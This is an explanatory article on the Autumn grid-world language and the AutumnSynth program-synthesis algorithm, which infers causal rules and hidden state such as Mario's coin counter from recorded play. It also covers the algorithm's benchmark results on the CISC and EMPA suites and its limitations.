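# Autumn: learning causal programs from observed grid worlds

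## What problem does Autumn address, and how does the language describe a world?

Autumn is a programming language for describing small worlds on a two-dimensional grid, in which colored objects move, touch one another and respond to a player's clicks and key presses. Its designers built it to study how to work out the rules of an unfamiliar system by watching it, a problem shared by artificial intelligence and cognitive science. A companion algorithm, AutumnSynth, takes a recording of such a world and writes an Autumn program that reproduces it.

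A child with a new toy or video game can usually figure out how it works after a few minutes of play. In *Combining Functional and Automata Synthesis to Discover Causal Reactive Programs*, Das, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2023) call the general problem of figuring out how something works theory induction. They count the child's understanding of the toy as a theory, just like a scientific theory, because it explains what the child has seen. They are most interested in causal theories, which also let people predict how the toy will react to something nobody has tried yet.

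*Causal Inductive Synthesis Corpus*, by Tavares, Das and colleagues, introduced Autumn and a collection of example worlds known as CISC in 2020, at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In 2021 the group presented early versions of the algorithm at two more workshops, in Das, Tenenbaum and colleagues' *Synthesis of Causal Reactive Programs with Structured Latent State* and Das, Tavares and colleagues' *AutumnSynth*. The full account came out in January 2023 at POPL, a leading conference on programming languages. By then Zenna Tavares was affiliated with Basis Research Institute, a nonprofit that aims, according to Basis' *Our Mission*, to understand and build intelligence and to help society solve intractable problems. Tavares is a co-founder and director of Basis, and Ria Das works there part time. Their two co-authors on the POPL paper, the MIT professors Armando Solar-Lezama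 and Joshua Tenenbaum, advise it.

### A theory as a program

Program synthesis automatically constructs a program that meets a given specification, usually to save programmers work. In the Autumn project, the specification is a recording of observations, and the synthesized program is a theory of whatever produced them.

In *Autumn* (2023), Basis gives several reasons for treating theories as programs. Running a program can simulate the thing it describes. Programmers build large programs from small parts, and a theory of a complicated mechanism could be built the same way. Changing one input or one line and running the program again answers a what-if question. People can often read programs, unlike the weights of a neural network. In *Combining Functional and Automata Synthesis to Learn Causal Reactive Programs*, Das (2022) adds that a synthesizer can find a program from little data, whereas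 deep learning needs a lot.

Readability is the most doubtful of these advantages. In the Mario program that AutumnSynth wrote for the 2021 paper, the variable that counts coins is named `globalVar1`, and Das and colleagues had to add a comment by hand to identify it.

The main alternative to programs for representing causes is the causal graphical model, a diagram in which arrows run from variables to the variables they affect. Tavares and colleagues show the limits of such diagrams with a microwave oven, whose control logic is already a program. The oven heats only if the door is shut and someone has entered a time and pressed start. The temperature then rises smoothly while the display counts down in whole seconds. They consider this difficult or impossible to express in a graphical model. Their milder 2021 claim, that graphical models cannot express such mechanisms concisely, is easier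 to defend. A graphical model can include a copy of every variable for each time step, but it then grows with the length of the recording. It also needs a fixed list of variables, while a game may create new objects as it runs.

### What the screen does not show

The running example of the POPL paper is a small game modeled on Super Mario. Mario is a single red cell that moves left and right and jumps onto platforms when the player presses the arrow keys. He collects gold coins around the grid by touching them. A click makes Mario shoot a bullet upward, but each bullet uses up a coin, and clicking does nothing if he has none. An enemy moves back and forth along the top and disappears if a bullet hits it. The number of coins Mario has is not shown on the screen.

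That last rule makes the game hard to learn from a trace, which is a recorded sequence of grid frames with the player's action at each step. Synthesis from examples normally looks for a function that turns each given input into its given output. Here the input would be a frame and an action, and the output would be the next frame, but the frame doesn't show everything that determines what happens next. For example, suppose Mario picks up one coin, returns to the floor, shoots and misses. Once the bullet has gone and the enemy is back in the same place, the frame can look exactly as it did before the shot. Clicking produced a bullet the first time but produces nothing now, so no function of the frame and the click can give both results.

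The two moments differ in latent state, information that affects what happens but does not show on the grid. A synthesizer has to infer that this state exists and then find out what changes it. According to Das and colleagues, earlier methods had handled only parts of this problem. Some could infer an unseen input, but only one with a fixed value. Research on reactive synthesis produced programs that respond to events and keep hidden state, but mostly from specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. Writing such a specification requires already knowing the rules. The project closest in aim, the Apperception Engine of Richard Evans and colleagues, builds causal theories from perceptual data as logic programs. It leaves the entire search to an external solver, which Das and colleagues give as one reason it handles only small problems. AutumnSynth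 first looks for rules that use only the visible grid and adds a hidden variable, such as a coin counter, where those fail.

### Learning from a recording, and learning by playing

Tavares and colleagues posed two challenges in 2020. In the first, passive discovery, the learner receives recordings of an unknown Autumn program and has no influence over what they contain. It must return a program of its own, m̂. Scoring uses new recordings from the unknown program, M of them, each with a sequence of actions aᵢ and a sequence of frames oᵢ:

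score(m̂) = (1/M) Σᵢ p( sim(m̂, aᵢ) = oᵢ )

Here sim(m̂, aᵢ) is the result of running the learner's program on the same actions, which may vary from run to run if the program involves chance. The score is the average probability that m̂ assigns to what really happened. This measure is harsh because every term is either 1 or 0 for a program without randomness, so one wrong cell in one frame gives the whole recording a score of 0.

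The second challenge, active discovery, gives the learner no recordings. The learner has to choose its own clicks and key presses, remember what followed, and decide when to stop before writing the program. The scoring is the same, except that the organizers fix the random seed so that each world behaves consistently. Neither challenge involves points or winning. Tavares and colleagues thought any complete model of scientific discovery would need the active version, since scientists must decide which experiments to run. AutumnSynth addresses only the passive challenge, where a person plays the game and the algorithm learns from whatever that person tries.

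### The language, by way of Mario

Autumn is a functional reactive language. Such languages build programs from mathematical functions, and add values that change over time and events that change those values. A direct inspiration for the project was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles by François Chollet in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and must infer how the first grid in each pair becomes the second. Autumn worlds have similar relations between objects, but they also unfold in time. They include games and simplified natural processes, such as water running into a sink or plants growing in sunlight.

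Every Autumn program has four parts. The first sets the grid size and background color. The second defines object types, each with a shape (a list of colored cells around a center) and sometimes extra fields. Mario is one red cell, and a platform is three orange cells in a row. The enemy takes up six cells and has a true-or-false field, `movingLeft`, for its current direction.

The third part defines streams, which are values that evolve step by step. `init` gives a stream's first value, `next` gives an expression to recompute at each later step, and `prev` retrieves the value from the step before. Two of Mario's streams look like this:

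```
mario    = init (Mario (Pos 7 15))       % starts on the bottom row
           next (moveDownNoCollision (prev mario))

numCoins = init 0                        % starts with no coins
           next (prev numCoins)
```

The first `next` expression implements gravity by moving Mario down one cell at each step unless something is in the way. The second keeps the coin count unchanged. `numCoins` is latent because it is a number, and only objects appear on the grid.

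Everything else that happens in the game comes from the fourth part, the on-clauses. An on-clause pairs an event, which is any true-or-false condition on the program's state or the player's action, with one or more changes. This one collects a coin:

```
on intersects (prev mario) (prev coins)  % Mario touches a coin
  numCoins = (prev numCoins) + 1         % the hidden count goes up
  coins = removeObj coins (-> obj (intersects (prev mario) (prev obj)))
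```

The arrow in the last line introduces a small unnamed function, here a test that picks out which coin to remove. Shooting needs a click and at least one coin:

```
on clicked && ((prev numCoins) > 0)      % a click with a coin in hand
  numCoins = (prev numCoins) - 1         % pay for the shot
  bullets = addObj bullets (Bullet ((prev mario).origin))
```

On-clauses run from top to bottom after the `next` expressions, and each one starts from the state the earlier ones produced. A later clause can therefore add to an earlier change or replace it. Das and colleagues note that this differs from other languages of the family, such as Elm, and they chose it because it makes many programs much shorter and therefore easier to synthesize. For example, a program can put "Mario falls" first, with the condition `true`, and follow it with clauses for moving left and right. When the player presses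 the left arrow, the later clause overrides the fall. Without this convention, the rule for falling would need a condition that listed every exception.

The drawback is that a reader can't fully understand a clause without looking at the ones below it. For example, if the two clauses above appear in that order and Mario has two coins and touches a third just as the player clicks, the first clause sets the count to three. The second also works from the previous value, two, and replaces the three with one. The final count reflects the coin spent on the bullet but not the new coin, which has still disappeared from the grid.

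### The formal model, and what it means to infer a program

For the synthesis problem Das and colleagues reduce the language to a simpler mathematical form. A state X consists of a set of objects, each with a type, a position and data fields, and a set of latent variables, which are integers. An action is an arrow key, a click at some position or nothing at all. If H stands for the most recent state and action together, and the program has m on-clauses o₁ to oₘ, then the transition function F gives the new state:

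F(H) = oₘ( … o₂( o₁( next(H), H ), H ) … , H )

The formula is evaluated from the inside out. First, `next` makes the default changes to everything. Then each on-clause in turn takes the latest state and H, and either applies its change or, if its event is false, returns the state unchanged. H allows a clause to use `prev`. A separate observation function, Z, draws each object's shape at its position and discards the rest. The grid therefore doesn't show the coin count or the enemy's `movingLeft` field, although a viewer can guess `movingLeft` from the enemy's motion.

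The current version of the language keeps this design. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes an Autumn program as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action and possibly chance, and the observer sees only part of the state. In the 2023 version, all objects were partly transparent, so none could hide another, but the current version shows only the topmost object in each cell.

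AutumnSynth must recover the object types, the initial state and the transition function from the frames O₁ to O_T and the actions A₁ to A_{T−1}. Many programs fit the same recording. When Mario moves one cell to the left, the rule could be "move left", "move left unless blocked" or perhaps "move toward the nearest platform". If the player clicks only while holding coins, a program without a coin counter also reproduces the recording. A program with one on-clause per time step, listing whatever changed at that moment, can fit any recording, but it predicts nothing about any other game. A good synthesizer therefore has to prefer rules that each cover many time steps, and it should be tested on recordings it has not seen.

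The rules count as causal partly because each on-clause has a direction, from an event to a change. Tavares and colleagues call the change an intervention, which in the study of causation means setting a variable directly, overriding the value its usual mechanism would have given it. An on-clause overrides the value from `next` in this way. One can also rerun a finished program without one of the clicks and see which bullets no longer appear.

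A synthesized rule can reproduce a recording without identifying the real cause. The player's clicks come from outside the game, so a recording with clicks at varied moments is a rough experiment on the effects of clicking. But nobody removes a coin by hand to see what follows, so the recording shows only that coins vanish whenever Mario touches them. Das and colleagues observed in 2021 that several events often fit the same change equally well. Programs that use different events make different causal claims but reproduce the same frames, so choosing between them requires another recording in which the events don't coincide.

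## How does AutumnSynth turn a recording into a program?

The user gives AutumnSynth a trace and a library of expressions, such as `moveLeft`, and it infers rules from the frames in four steps. Perception finds the objects in each frame, object tracking follows them from one frame to the next, update function synthesis describes every change with an Autumn expression, and cause synthesis looks for the event that triggered each change. The search for rules that use only the visible grid is called functional synthesis, and the construction of hidden variables is called automata synthesis. Das and colleagues regard combining these two methods as their main contribution, and they use fairly simple methods for perception and object tracking.

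### Finding objects and following them

The input is a list of colored cells for each frame. If two objects overlap, the list includes the cells of both, so AutumnSynth doesn't have to separate blended colors. The perception step can parse these cells into objects in two ways. Single-cell parsing treats every colored cell as its own object. Multi-cell parsing joins neighboring cells of the same color, which suits Mario's three-cell platforms but would merge two adjacent coins into one object. AutumnSynth runs the later steps on each parse in turn and returns the first program that works.

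For the Mario game, multi-cell parsing gives three object types: the platform, the six-cell enemy, and a single cell that can have any color. Mario, the coins and the bullets all belong to the third type, so at this stage only color distinguishes them. The program that Das and colleagues printed in 2021 still keeps them in one list, and its rule for gravity has to check that an object is red.

Tracking pairs each object with the nearest one in the next frame, measured by Manhattan distance, which is the number of columns between two positions plus the number of rows. No two objects can share a partner, and any object left over must have appeared or disappeared. The method assumes that objects rarely move far in one time step. Mario's jump covers four cells, but tracking can still match him correctly because coins that haven't moved pair with themselves in the next frame, which leaves Mario's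 new position free.

### Describing each change

The third step builds a table called the update function matrix, with a row for each object and a column for each time step. At first, the cell for object x at time t holds every library expression that would have produced the observed change:

M̂(x, t) = { f in the library : f(x) is x's partner in the next frame }

If an object has just appeared or disappeared, the cell holds `addObj` or `removeObj` instead. When Mario moves left, his cell might contain three candidate rules: `moveLeft`, `moveLeftNoCollision` and `moveClosest` with platforms as the target.

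The final program needs a single expression in each cell, and the number of possible selections grows very fast with the number of cells. Ten cells with three candidates each allow 59,049 selections. A bad selection can also make the next step impossible. In a 2022 working draft, Das and colleagues give the example of an object whose first move fits only `moveLeft`, while its next two fit both `moveLeft` and `nextLiquid`. (`nextLiquid` makes an object behave like water, falling if it can and otherwise moving sideways if that leads to a lower place.) Choosing `moveLeft` all three times requires one event that is true at times 1, 2 and 3, whereas choosing `nextLiquid` for the last two requires one event for time 1 and another for times 2 and 3. Such events may not exist.

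AutumnSynth narrows the choice with heuristics, most of which favor expressions that fit often. For each object type, it counts the cells in which an expression u is a candidate:

count(u) = number of pairs (x, t), with x of that type, such that u is in M̂(x, t)

A rule called type consistency then requires objects of the same type to use the same expression wherever it fits. If that expression isn't available in an object's cell, the object must use the available one with the highest count. For example, in a program called Ice, both `moveDown` and `nextLiquid` fit a drop of water in free fall, but `nextLiquid` has the higher count because it also fits the steps when water spreads sideways or comes to rest. A further filter removes selections that use any expression outside the type's two most frequent ones, unless neither is available in a cell.

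Counting can't settle every case. An object may stay still because nothing moved it or because its move was blocked. If the rest of the object's row shows it moving at other times, AutumnSynth treats a blocked move as more likely. The filtering produces a ranked list of matrices with one expression per cell. In the last step, AutumnSynth tries these matrices in order until one leads to a complete program.

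AutumnSynth prefers frequent expressions, which keeps the number of on-clauses small. This preference is a guess about how people write such programs, and AutumnSynth can choose a more common expression over the true rule when both fit the same frames.

### Matching events to changes

For each update function that objects of a type undergo, cause synthesis looks for an event that is true exactly when the function occurred. Objects of the same type share their on-clauses, so one event must account for the update in all of them. The basic events include clicks, key presses, and contact between objects. Others test a property of a single object, such as its color, so that a rule can affect only some objects of a type. AutumnSynth combines basic events with "and" and "or", starting with the shortest combinations and stopping at four events, or five if "or" joins them all. It doesn't allow events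 such as "the time is 17", which would let a program memorize the recording.

Exact matching is too strict, however, because on-clauses can override each other: when Mario moves left, the move may be hiding a fall. AutumnSynth puts more frequent update functions earlier in the program, so less frequent ones can override them. It then gives each update function u a value U for every object and time:

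- 1 if the object underwent u;
- ½ if it underwent a less frequent function, which could have hidden u;
- 0 otherwise.

An event matches if it is true wherever U is 1 and false wherever U is 0. Where U is ½, either value will do. (The formula that Das and colleagues print for the ½ case has the frequencies the other way round, but their explanation of it and the order of the generated code both require this version.)

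Suppose that Mario moves left at times 1, 4 and 5 and that falling is the more frequent function over the whole recording. "Falling" here includes standing on the floor, because `moveDownNoCollision` leaves him in place if he can't go down.

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Mario does | left | falls | falls | left | left |
| U for falling | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Event `true` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
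| U for moving left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Event `left` (arrow key) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The event `true` matches falling and `left` matches moving left, so the program needs only two short rules. Without the ½ values, AutumnSynth would have to find an event that was true only at times 2 and 3. But with them, the recording tests a rule less often, and at times 1, 4 and 5 it provides no evidence about what makes Mario fall.

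### When no visible event fits

This search fails for firing a bullet because the grid doesn't show whether Mario has a coin. AutumnSynth treats the failure as a sign that the state is incomplete.

AutumnSynth first chooses a co-occurring event, one that is true every time the update function occurs. Such an event may also be true at other times, which are called false positives, so it picks the event with the fewest. For bullets this is `clicked`. The candidates come from a smaller list than the one for ordinary events, which the user draws up. A wrong choice can make all the later steps fail, as Das and colleagues found with some programs in 2022. They suggested also trying the second-best and third-best events.

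AutumnSynth still has to tell the successful clicks from the others. It treats this as a classic problem in computer science, which is to find the smallest finite automaton that accepts one given set of sequences and rejects another. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them as it reads a sequence. It accepts the sequence if it finishes reading in one of its designated accept states. AutumnSynth builds the two sets from the recording by taking the history of the game from the start up to each click. Histories that end with a bullet go into the accepted set, and the rest go into the rejected set.

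Any automaton that separates the two sets solves the problem. AutumnSynth stores its current state in a new latent variable and uses this event:

```
clicked && (latentVar in [accept states])
```

The event is constructed to be true on every click that fired a bullet and false on every click that didn't, so this match doesn't show that the hidden variable is real. In experiments with single recordings, Das and colleagues had AutumnSynth try visible events with up to two parts, then automata synthesis, and only then longer visible events. A program could therefore contain a hidden variable where a longer visible event would have been enough.

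### Working out the coin counter

Das and colleagues work through a short Mario recording in which the player clicks eight times. Bullets appear at times 5, 6 and 9, but not at times 1, 2, 7, 10 and 11. Their heuristic method first guesses the hidden state at each click, labeling it 1 if a bullet appeared and 2 if not. It then looks for events that explain why the label changes.

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
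|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of click | none | none | no click | bullet | bullet | none | bullet | none | none |
| First labels | 2 | 2 | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| After splitting state 1 | 2 | 2 | – | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Final labels | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Coins held | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The label changes from 1 to 2 between times 6 and 7 and again between times 9 and 10. The event `clicked` matches these changes most closely, since the player clicked at times 6 and 9. However, the player also clicked at time 5, when the label stayed at 1. A rule that moved from state 1 to state 2 on every click would leave Mario unable to shoot at time 6.

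The method therefore splits state 1 by giving time 5 a new label, 3. Now a click in state 1 always leads to state 2, and the click at time 5 leads from state 3 to state 1. The split creates a new problem, because the label jumps from 2 to 3 between times 2 and 5. Touching a coin can't explain this jump alone, since it also takes state 2 to state 1 between times 7 and 9. But Mario touches two coins between times 2 and 5. Adding state 1 at time 3, after the first of them, resolves the conflict. The automaton now has three states and four transitions:

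- from 2 to 1 when Mario touches a coin;
- from 1 to 3 when Mario touches a coin;
- from 3 to 1 on a click;
- from 1 to 2 on a click.

State 2 corresponds to having no coins, state 1 to having one, and state 3 to having two. The Mario program that Das and colleagues printed in 2021 contains the same automaton. With readable names in place of the generated ones, its rules are:

```
latentVar = init 2 next (prev latentVar)          % 2 = no coins

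on clicked && ((prev latentVar) in [1, 3])        % one or two coins
  bullets = addObj bullets (Bullet ((prev mario).origin))

on (intersects (prev mario) (prev coins)) && ((prev latentVar) == 2)
  latentVar = 1
on (intersects (prev mario) (prev coins)) && ((prev latentVar) == 1)
  latentVar = 3
on clicked && ((prev latentVar) == 3)
  latentVar = 1
on clicked && ((prev latentVar) == 1)
  latentVar = 2
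```

The original game uses addition and subtraction, whereas the synthesized program lists each case separately. It behaves like a coin counter, but nothing in it represents the idea of a number. It also has no rule for touching a coin while in state 3, so a player who collected all three coins before shooting would get only two bullets.

A second latent variable in the same program determines whether the enemy moves left or right. It changes when the enemy's center reaches column 2 or column 13. Latent variables can also belong to individual objects. In that case, AutumnSynth adds a field to the object type, and each object has its own value.

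### Three ways to find the automaton

Das and colleagues implemented three methods of automata synthesis and compared them on a program called Gravity I. The program has four direction buttons, and a white block moves one cell at every step in the direction the player clicked last. Nothing on the grid shows which button that was, so no visible event explains `moveLeft`, `moveRight`, `moveUp` or `moveDown`. The block never stops, so the co-occurring event for all four is `true`.

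Full Sketch looks for one automaton that explains all four movements, with different accept states for each. It uses Sketch, a synthesis system by Solar-Lezama that relies on a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Each update function needs at least one accept state of its own, so the search starts with as many states as there are functions and adds one whenever it fails. For Gravity I it starts at four, which is correct because each direction needs one state. The event for moving left is then `true && latentVar == 1`, and the other three have the same form. The search is harder when the automaton needs many more states than there are functions. The program Count V needs 11 states for three functions, so the solver must first rule out every size from three to ten.

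Divide-and-Conquer Sketch gives the solver four smaller problems. The automaton for `moveLeft` needs only two states, one for when the left button was the last one clicked and one for when it wasn't. The method then combines the four automata into their product, which runs them side by side and treats each combination of their states as one state. Four two-state automata have 16 combinations, but only four can occur here because exactly one direction is active at a time.

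Combining the smallest automaton for each function doesn't always give the smallest product. For example, a hidden dial might move one notch with each key press, with two buttons that work only at certain positions. In the recording, button A fails after zero presses, works after one and fails after two. The smallest automaton for A has two states and switches between them at each press. Button B works after two presses and after five, but not after zero, one, three or four, so it needs a cycle of three states. Together, the two automata go through six combinations of states before repeating. A three-state cycle would also explain button A, and because it would move in step with B's, the product would have only three states.

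The divide-and-conquer method therefore collects several automata for each function, forms all their products and keeps the smallest. In practice it collects only a few, and Das and colleagues reported in 2022 that the product was often not the best one and that many of the resulting programs generalized less accurately. The method's advantage depends on whether the hidden state divides into independent parts. It solved the program Swap, whose eight-state automaton is the product of eight automata with two or three states each, while Full Sketch ran out of time. In Count IV, a particle moves left or right depending on which arrow key the player has pressed more often. The method has no advantage there because explaining the leftward moves alone requires the whole count.

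The Heuristic method found Mario's coin counter. On Gravity I, it labels each time step by the direction the block moved. Every change of label coincides with a click on the button for the new direction, so the method finds the transitions without splitting any states. Das and colleagues compare the method to abstraction refinement, a technique in program verification that starts with a coarse model and adds detail wherever the model produces an error.

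The paper also states that the heuristic is incomplete, meaning that it can fail even when a suitable automaton exists. At each failure, it greedily picks the event that comes closest to explaining a change, then splits states to remove the mismatches. If a different event was the real cause, those splits can lead the search away from the solution. The heuristic also relies on tricks suited to these particular grid worlds. Full Sketch makes fewer such assumptions, but the solver can't handle large automata.

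All three methods produce an automaton with a fixed number of states. This is enough for a Mario game with three coins, but if new coins kept appearing, the count would have no upper limit, and AutumnSynth would build an automaton just large enough for the counts in the recording. In 2021, Das and colleagues hoped to add an abstraction step that would turn such an automaton into a general counter. The 2023 algorithm still produces only the finite approximation.

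## How well did AutumnSynth work, and where did it fail?

Das and colleagues tested AutumnSynth on two collections of grid worlds. It found programs for 27 of the 30 worlds in CISC, which they wrote themselves, and for 21 of the 27 games in the EMPA suite, which comes from a different project. A program counted as a success if it reproduced the recording AutumnSynth had learned from. They separately tested 34 of the 48 programs on the harder task of predicting new recordings.

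### The CISC worlds

Besides Mario, CISC includes a version of Space Invaders. In Disease, sick particles infect healthy ones. In Wind, snow falls straight down or diagonally depending on a hidden wind direction, which the player changes with the arrow keys. Latent state affects 24 of the 30 worlds, and Count V has the largest automaton. The collection is less varied than its size suggests, because 11 of the programs are versions of three worlds: Gravity, Count and Double Count.

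Das and colleagues recorded a trace of each world by hand, trying to show every rule at least once. The traces have 17 to 243 frames. With a limit of 20 hours per program, the Heuristic method of automata synthesis solved 27 worlds, Full Sketch 22, and Divide-and-Conquer Sketch 18.

All three methods failed on Grow II, Sandcastle II and Mario II, although they solved a slightly different version of each. Plants grow longer stems in Grow II than in the original, and the enemy in Mario II has two lives instead of one. In Sandcastle II, the buttons have the same colors as the water and sand. This may have caused the perception step to fail, because it can distinguish single-cell objects only by color.

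The table gives a sample of the results, with run times in minutes. The last column is the score on new recordings.

| World | Frames | On-clauses | States in largest automaton | Heuristic | Full Sketch | Divide-and-Conquer | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | 24 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 100% |
| Gravity III | 27 | 32 | 9 | 2.1 | 2.9 | over 20 h | 100% |
| Count V | 149 | 22 | 11 | 3.5 | over 20 h | over 20 h | 100% |
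| Coins | 168 | 16 | 5 | 68.7 | over 20 h | over 20 h | 74.8% |
| Magnets | 183 | 12 | none | 113.2 | 248.9 | 273.8 | 23.9% |
| Mario | 81 | 16 | 3 | 168.1 | 200.1 | 241.8 | 84.6% |
| Sokoban | 243 | 9 | none | 521.8 | 836.7 | 1,123.5 | 73.3% |
| Space Invaders | 55 | 12 | none | 820.7 | 849.5 | over 20 h | 100% |

With the Heuristic method, AutumnSynth took less than four minutes on 16 of the 27 programs and more than an hour on eight. The search for visible events is a major reason for the long run times. AutumnSynth tries longer events last, so a world with complicated visible rules can take longer than one with a simple hidden counter. Space Invaders took almost 14 hours even though it has no hidden state, while Count V, which has some, took less than four minutes. Hidden state was often not the slow part. Das and colleagues suggest searching for the events of different rules in parallel,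 since the searches don't depend on each other.

Full Sketch ran out of time on Count III, Count IV, Count V, Water Plug and Coins. Automaton size alone doesn't explain these timeouts, since Gravity III and Count IV both need nine states. In Gravity III, each state corresponds to a different direction of motion, so the solver starts its search at the right size. Count IV has only three kinds of movement, so the solver starts with far too few states.

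### Predicting new recordings

To test whether the programs had learned general rules, Das and colleagues made new sequences of clicks and key presses for each CISC world. They ran the original program and the synthesized one on the same actions and looked for the first frame where the two differed. The score is

accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ dᵢ / Tᵢ

where N is the number of test recordings, Tᵢ is the length of recording i, and dᵢ is the number of frames before the first difference. If there is no difference, dᵢ equals Tᵢ. A program that is right for the first 60 frames of an 80-frame recording gets 75% for it, whereas the scoring rule from 2020 would have given it nothing.

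Of the 27 programs from the Heuristic method, 23 matched every test recording. The exceptions were Magnets, Sokoban, Coins and Mario.

These percentages don't measure how much of a program is wrong. A program missing a single rule loses almost the whole score if the test uses that rule in the second frame, and loses nothing if the test never uses it. Magnets, for example, scored 23.9% because its recording lacked only a few details, including one kind of diagonal motion. After Das and colleagues added a second recording, AutumnSynth wrote a program that scored 100%. Even a perfect score shows only that the two programs agree in the situations someone chose to test.

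### Learning to count coins

The errors in Mario and Coins have a different cause, since no single recording could have prevented them. Suppose Mario collects all three coins, shoots three times and then clicks once more without effect. This recording fits a coin counter, but it also fits a rule that touching any coin loads Mario's gun with three bullets. To tell these rules apart, the player could collect one coin and try to shoot twice. But that uses up a coin, and with only two left the player can never see what happens when Mario holds three.

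The repair is to record several games and join them end to end. AutumnSynth also needs to know where the joins are, so that it doesn't look for a rule that explains why everything suddenly returned to its starting position. Mario reached 100% with three recordings and a run time of 13.8 hours. Coins, a similar game with ten coins, needed seven:

| Recordings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
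| Total frames | 168 | 235 | 308 | 393 | 481 | 568 | 676 |
| Run time | 13.9 min | 35.1 min | 79.2 min | 3.0 h | 5.6 h | 9.6 h | 15.8 h |
| Transitions in the automaton | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Test score | 74.8% | 77.5% | 80.2% | 82.8% | 88.7% | 96.0% | 100% |

A counter needs two transitions for each coin, one for gaining it and one for spending it. The first program could therefore count to four, and each new recording taught it one more number. The cost rose steeply: four times as many frames took about 68 times as long. (These run times aren't comparable with those in the earlier table. Das and colleagues used a different computer and chose the right object parser and event list in advance.)

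They often made the extra recordings by looking for a mistake in the latest program and playing a game that exposed it. This resembles counterexample-guided synthesis, a standard technique in which a synthesizer proposes a program, receives an example that the program gets wrong, and tries again. Here, people who already had the correct program supplied the examples. A learner in an unfamiliar world would have to find them through its own experiments, as in the active discovery challenge.

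### Games from another project

The EMPA suite is named after the Exploration, Modeling, and Planning Agent, which Pedro Tsividis and colleagues described in 2021. Das and colleagues call it a third-party benchmark, although Tenenbaum worked on both projects. The suite's 27 games have 90 levels in total, but Das and colleagues used only the first level of each game. The later levels would have been a natural test of whether the learned rules carry over to a new layout.

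With up to 40 hours for each game, AutumnSynth solved 13 of the 16 games without latent state and 8 of the 11 with it. Of the games with latent state, Full Sketch solved only four and Divide-and-Conquer Sketch solved five. The game Preconditions took AutumnSynth 4.3 minutes, while Lemmings took 38.8 hours. The largest solution, for Aliens, has 37 on-clauses and an automaton with 14 states.

Das and colleagues changed the algorithm before running these tests. They skipped perception and gave AutumnSynth frames already divided into objects, which was easy because every object in the suite is a square of 10 by 10 pixels. Many EMPA objects move only at regular intervals, such as every 5 or 12 time steps, so they added a heuristic that looks for such patterns. They also added a library function for pushing, which would otherwise have required a long combination of events. They acknowledge that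 a new domain generally needs such adjustments. The EMPA results therefore show what AutumnSynth can do after its designers have adapted it to a set of games.

The most important change concerned chance. In 19 of the 27 games, some events are random, such as an enemy that fires a rocket with a certain probability at each step. The adapted AutumnSynth detects randomness by elimination. If it can't find a visible event for certain kinds of change, such as the appearance of a new object, it assigns this one:

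```
(uniformChoice (list 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10)) == 1
```

The event is true one time in ten, whatever the real probability is. If the real enemy fires once in a hundred steps, the synthesized enemy fires ten times as often.

The EMPA rule also conflicts with the approach that found Mario's coin counter, because it would make AutumnSynth treat an unexplained bullet as random instead of looking for hidden state. Both guesses are reasonable when an event has no visible cause, but AutumnSynth has no general way to choose between them. Its designers chose for each benchmark.

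Randomness also prevented most of the generalization tests. Das and colleagues scored only the programs for the seven solved games that involve no chance. Five matched every test recording, and the other two, for Water Game and Closing Gates, scored 98.9% and 97.5%. For the remaining 14 solved games, they checked by eye that each program fitted its own recording. They also describe typical errors in these programs. When several kinds of enemy can kill the player, the program often includes only one of them, because the game ends at the first death. The Aliens program has no rule for the player's death because the player never died in the recording.

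### How much the designers supplied

AutumnSynth relies on many hand-made choices, including the library of expressions and the heuristics for ranking explanations. Its designers used CISC programs to guide its development, so its score of 27 out of 30 partly reflects how well they tuned it to those worlds.

Das and colleagues reply that AutumnSynth is a template, and that a better method could replace any individual step. The experiments partly support this claim, since three quite different methods of automata synthesis worked inside the same system. But every run used the hand-written heuristics. Das and colleagues hope that later versions could learn some of these heuristics, along with a library of useful functions.

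They also argue that the limits on events keep the programs from memorizing their recordings. The Aliens program, for example, has 37 on-clauses for 318 frames. But the Gravity III program has 32 on-clauses for only 27 frames, more than it would need with one rule per time step. The Gravity III program's perfect score on new recordings is better evidence that it learned general rules.

The paper attributes the remaining errors to incomplete recordings and notes that more recordings can fix them. Adding recordings worked in all four worlds where it was tried: Magnets, Mario, Coins and Water Game. But this means AutumnSynth depends on a player who shows it everything, which someone who doesn't yet understand a world can't be sure of doing.

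### The Sokoban comparison

Das and colleagues compare the speed of AutumnSynth and the Apperception Engine on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes blocks around a grid. They report that the Apperception Engine took 48 hours to produce a model from 17 frames. AutumnSynth took 19 minutes on the EMPA version of the game, from about 200 frames, and almost nine hours on the CISC version, from 243 frames.

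The AutumnSynth paper cites *Evaluating the Apperception Engine*, by Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020), for the 48-hour figure. That paper tests the engine on five other kinds of problem, including nursery tunes and cellular automata, and leaves player actions for later work. The Sokoban experiment is in *Making sense of raw input*, by Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues (2021), and differs from the AutumnSynth tests in ways that make the run times hard to compare.

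In that experiment, the engine could spend up to 48 hours on each recording looking for the best-scoring theory, whereas AutumnSynth stops at the first program that fits. The engine's input was also much harder to interpret. Although Evans and colleagues gave it the positions of the grid squares, it received noisy black-and-white images and had to train a small neural network to recognize the objects while it worked out the rules. AutumnSynth received clean lists of colored cells and, in the EMPA version, objects that were already separated and a ready-made function for pushing.

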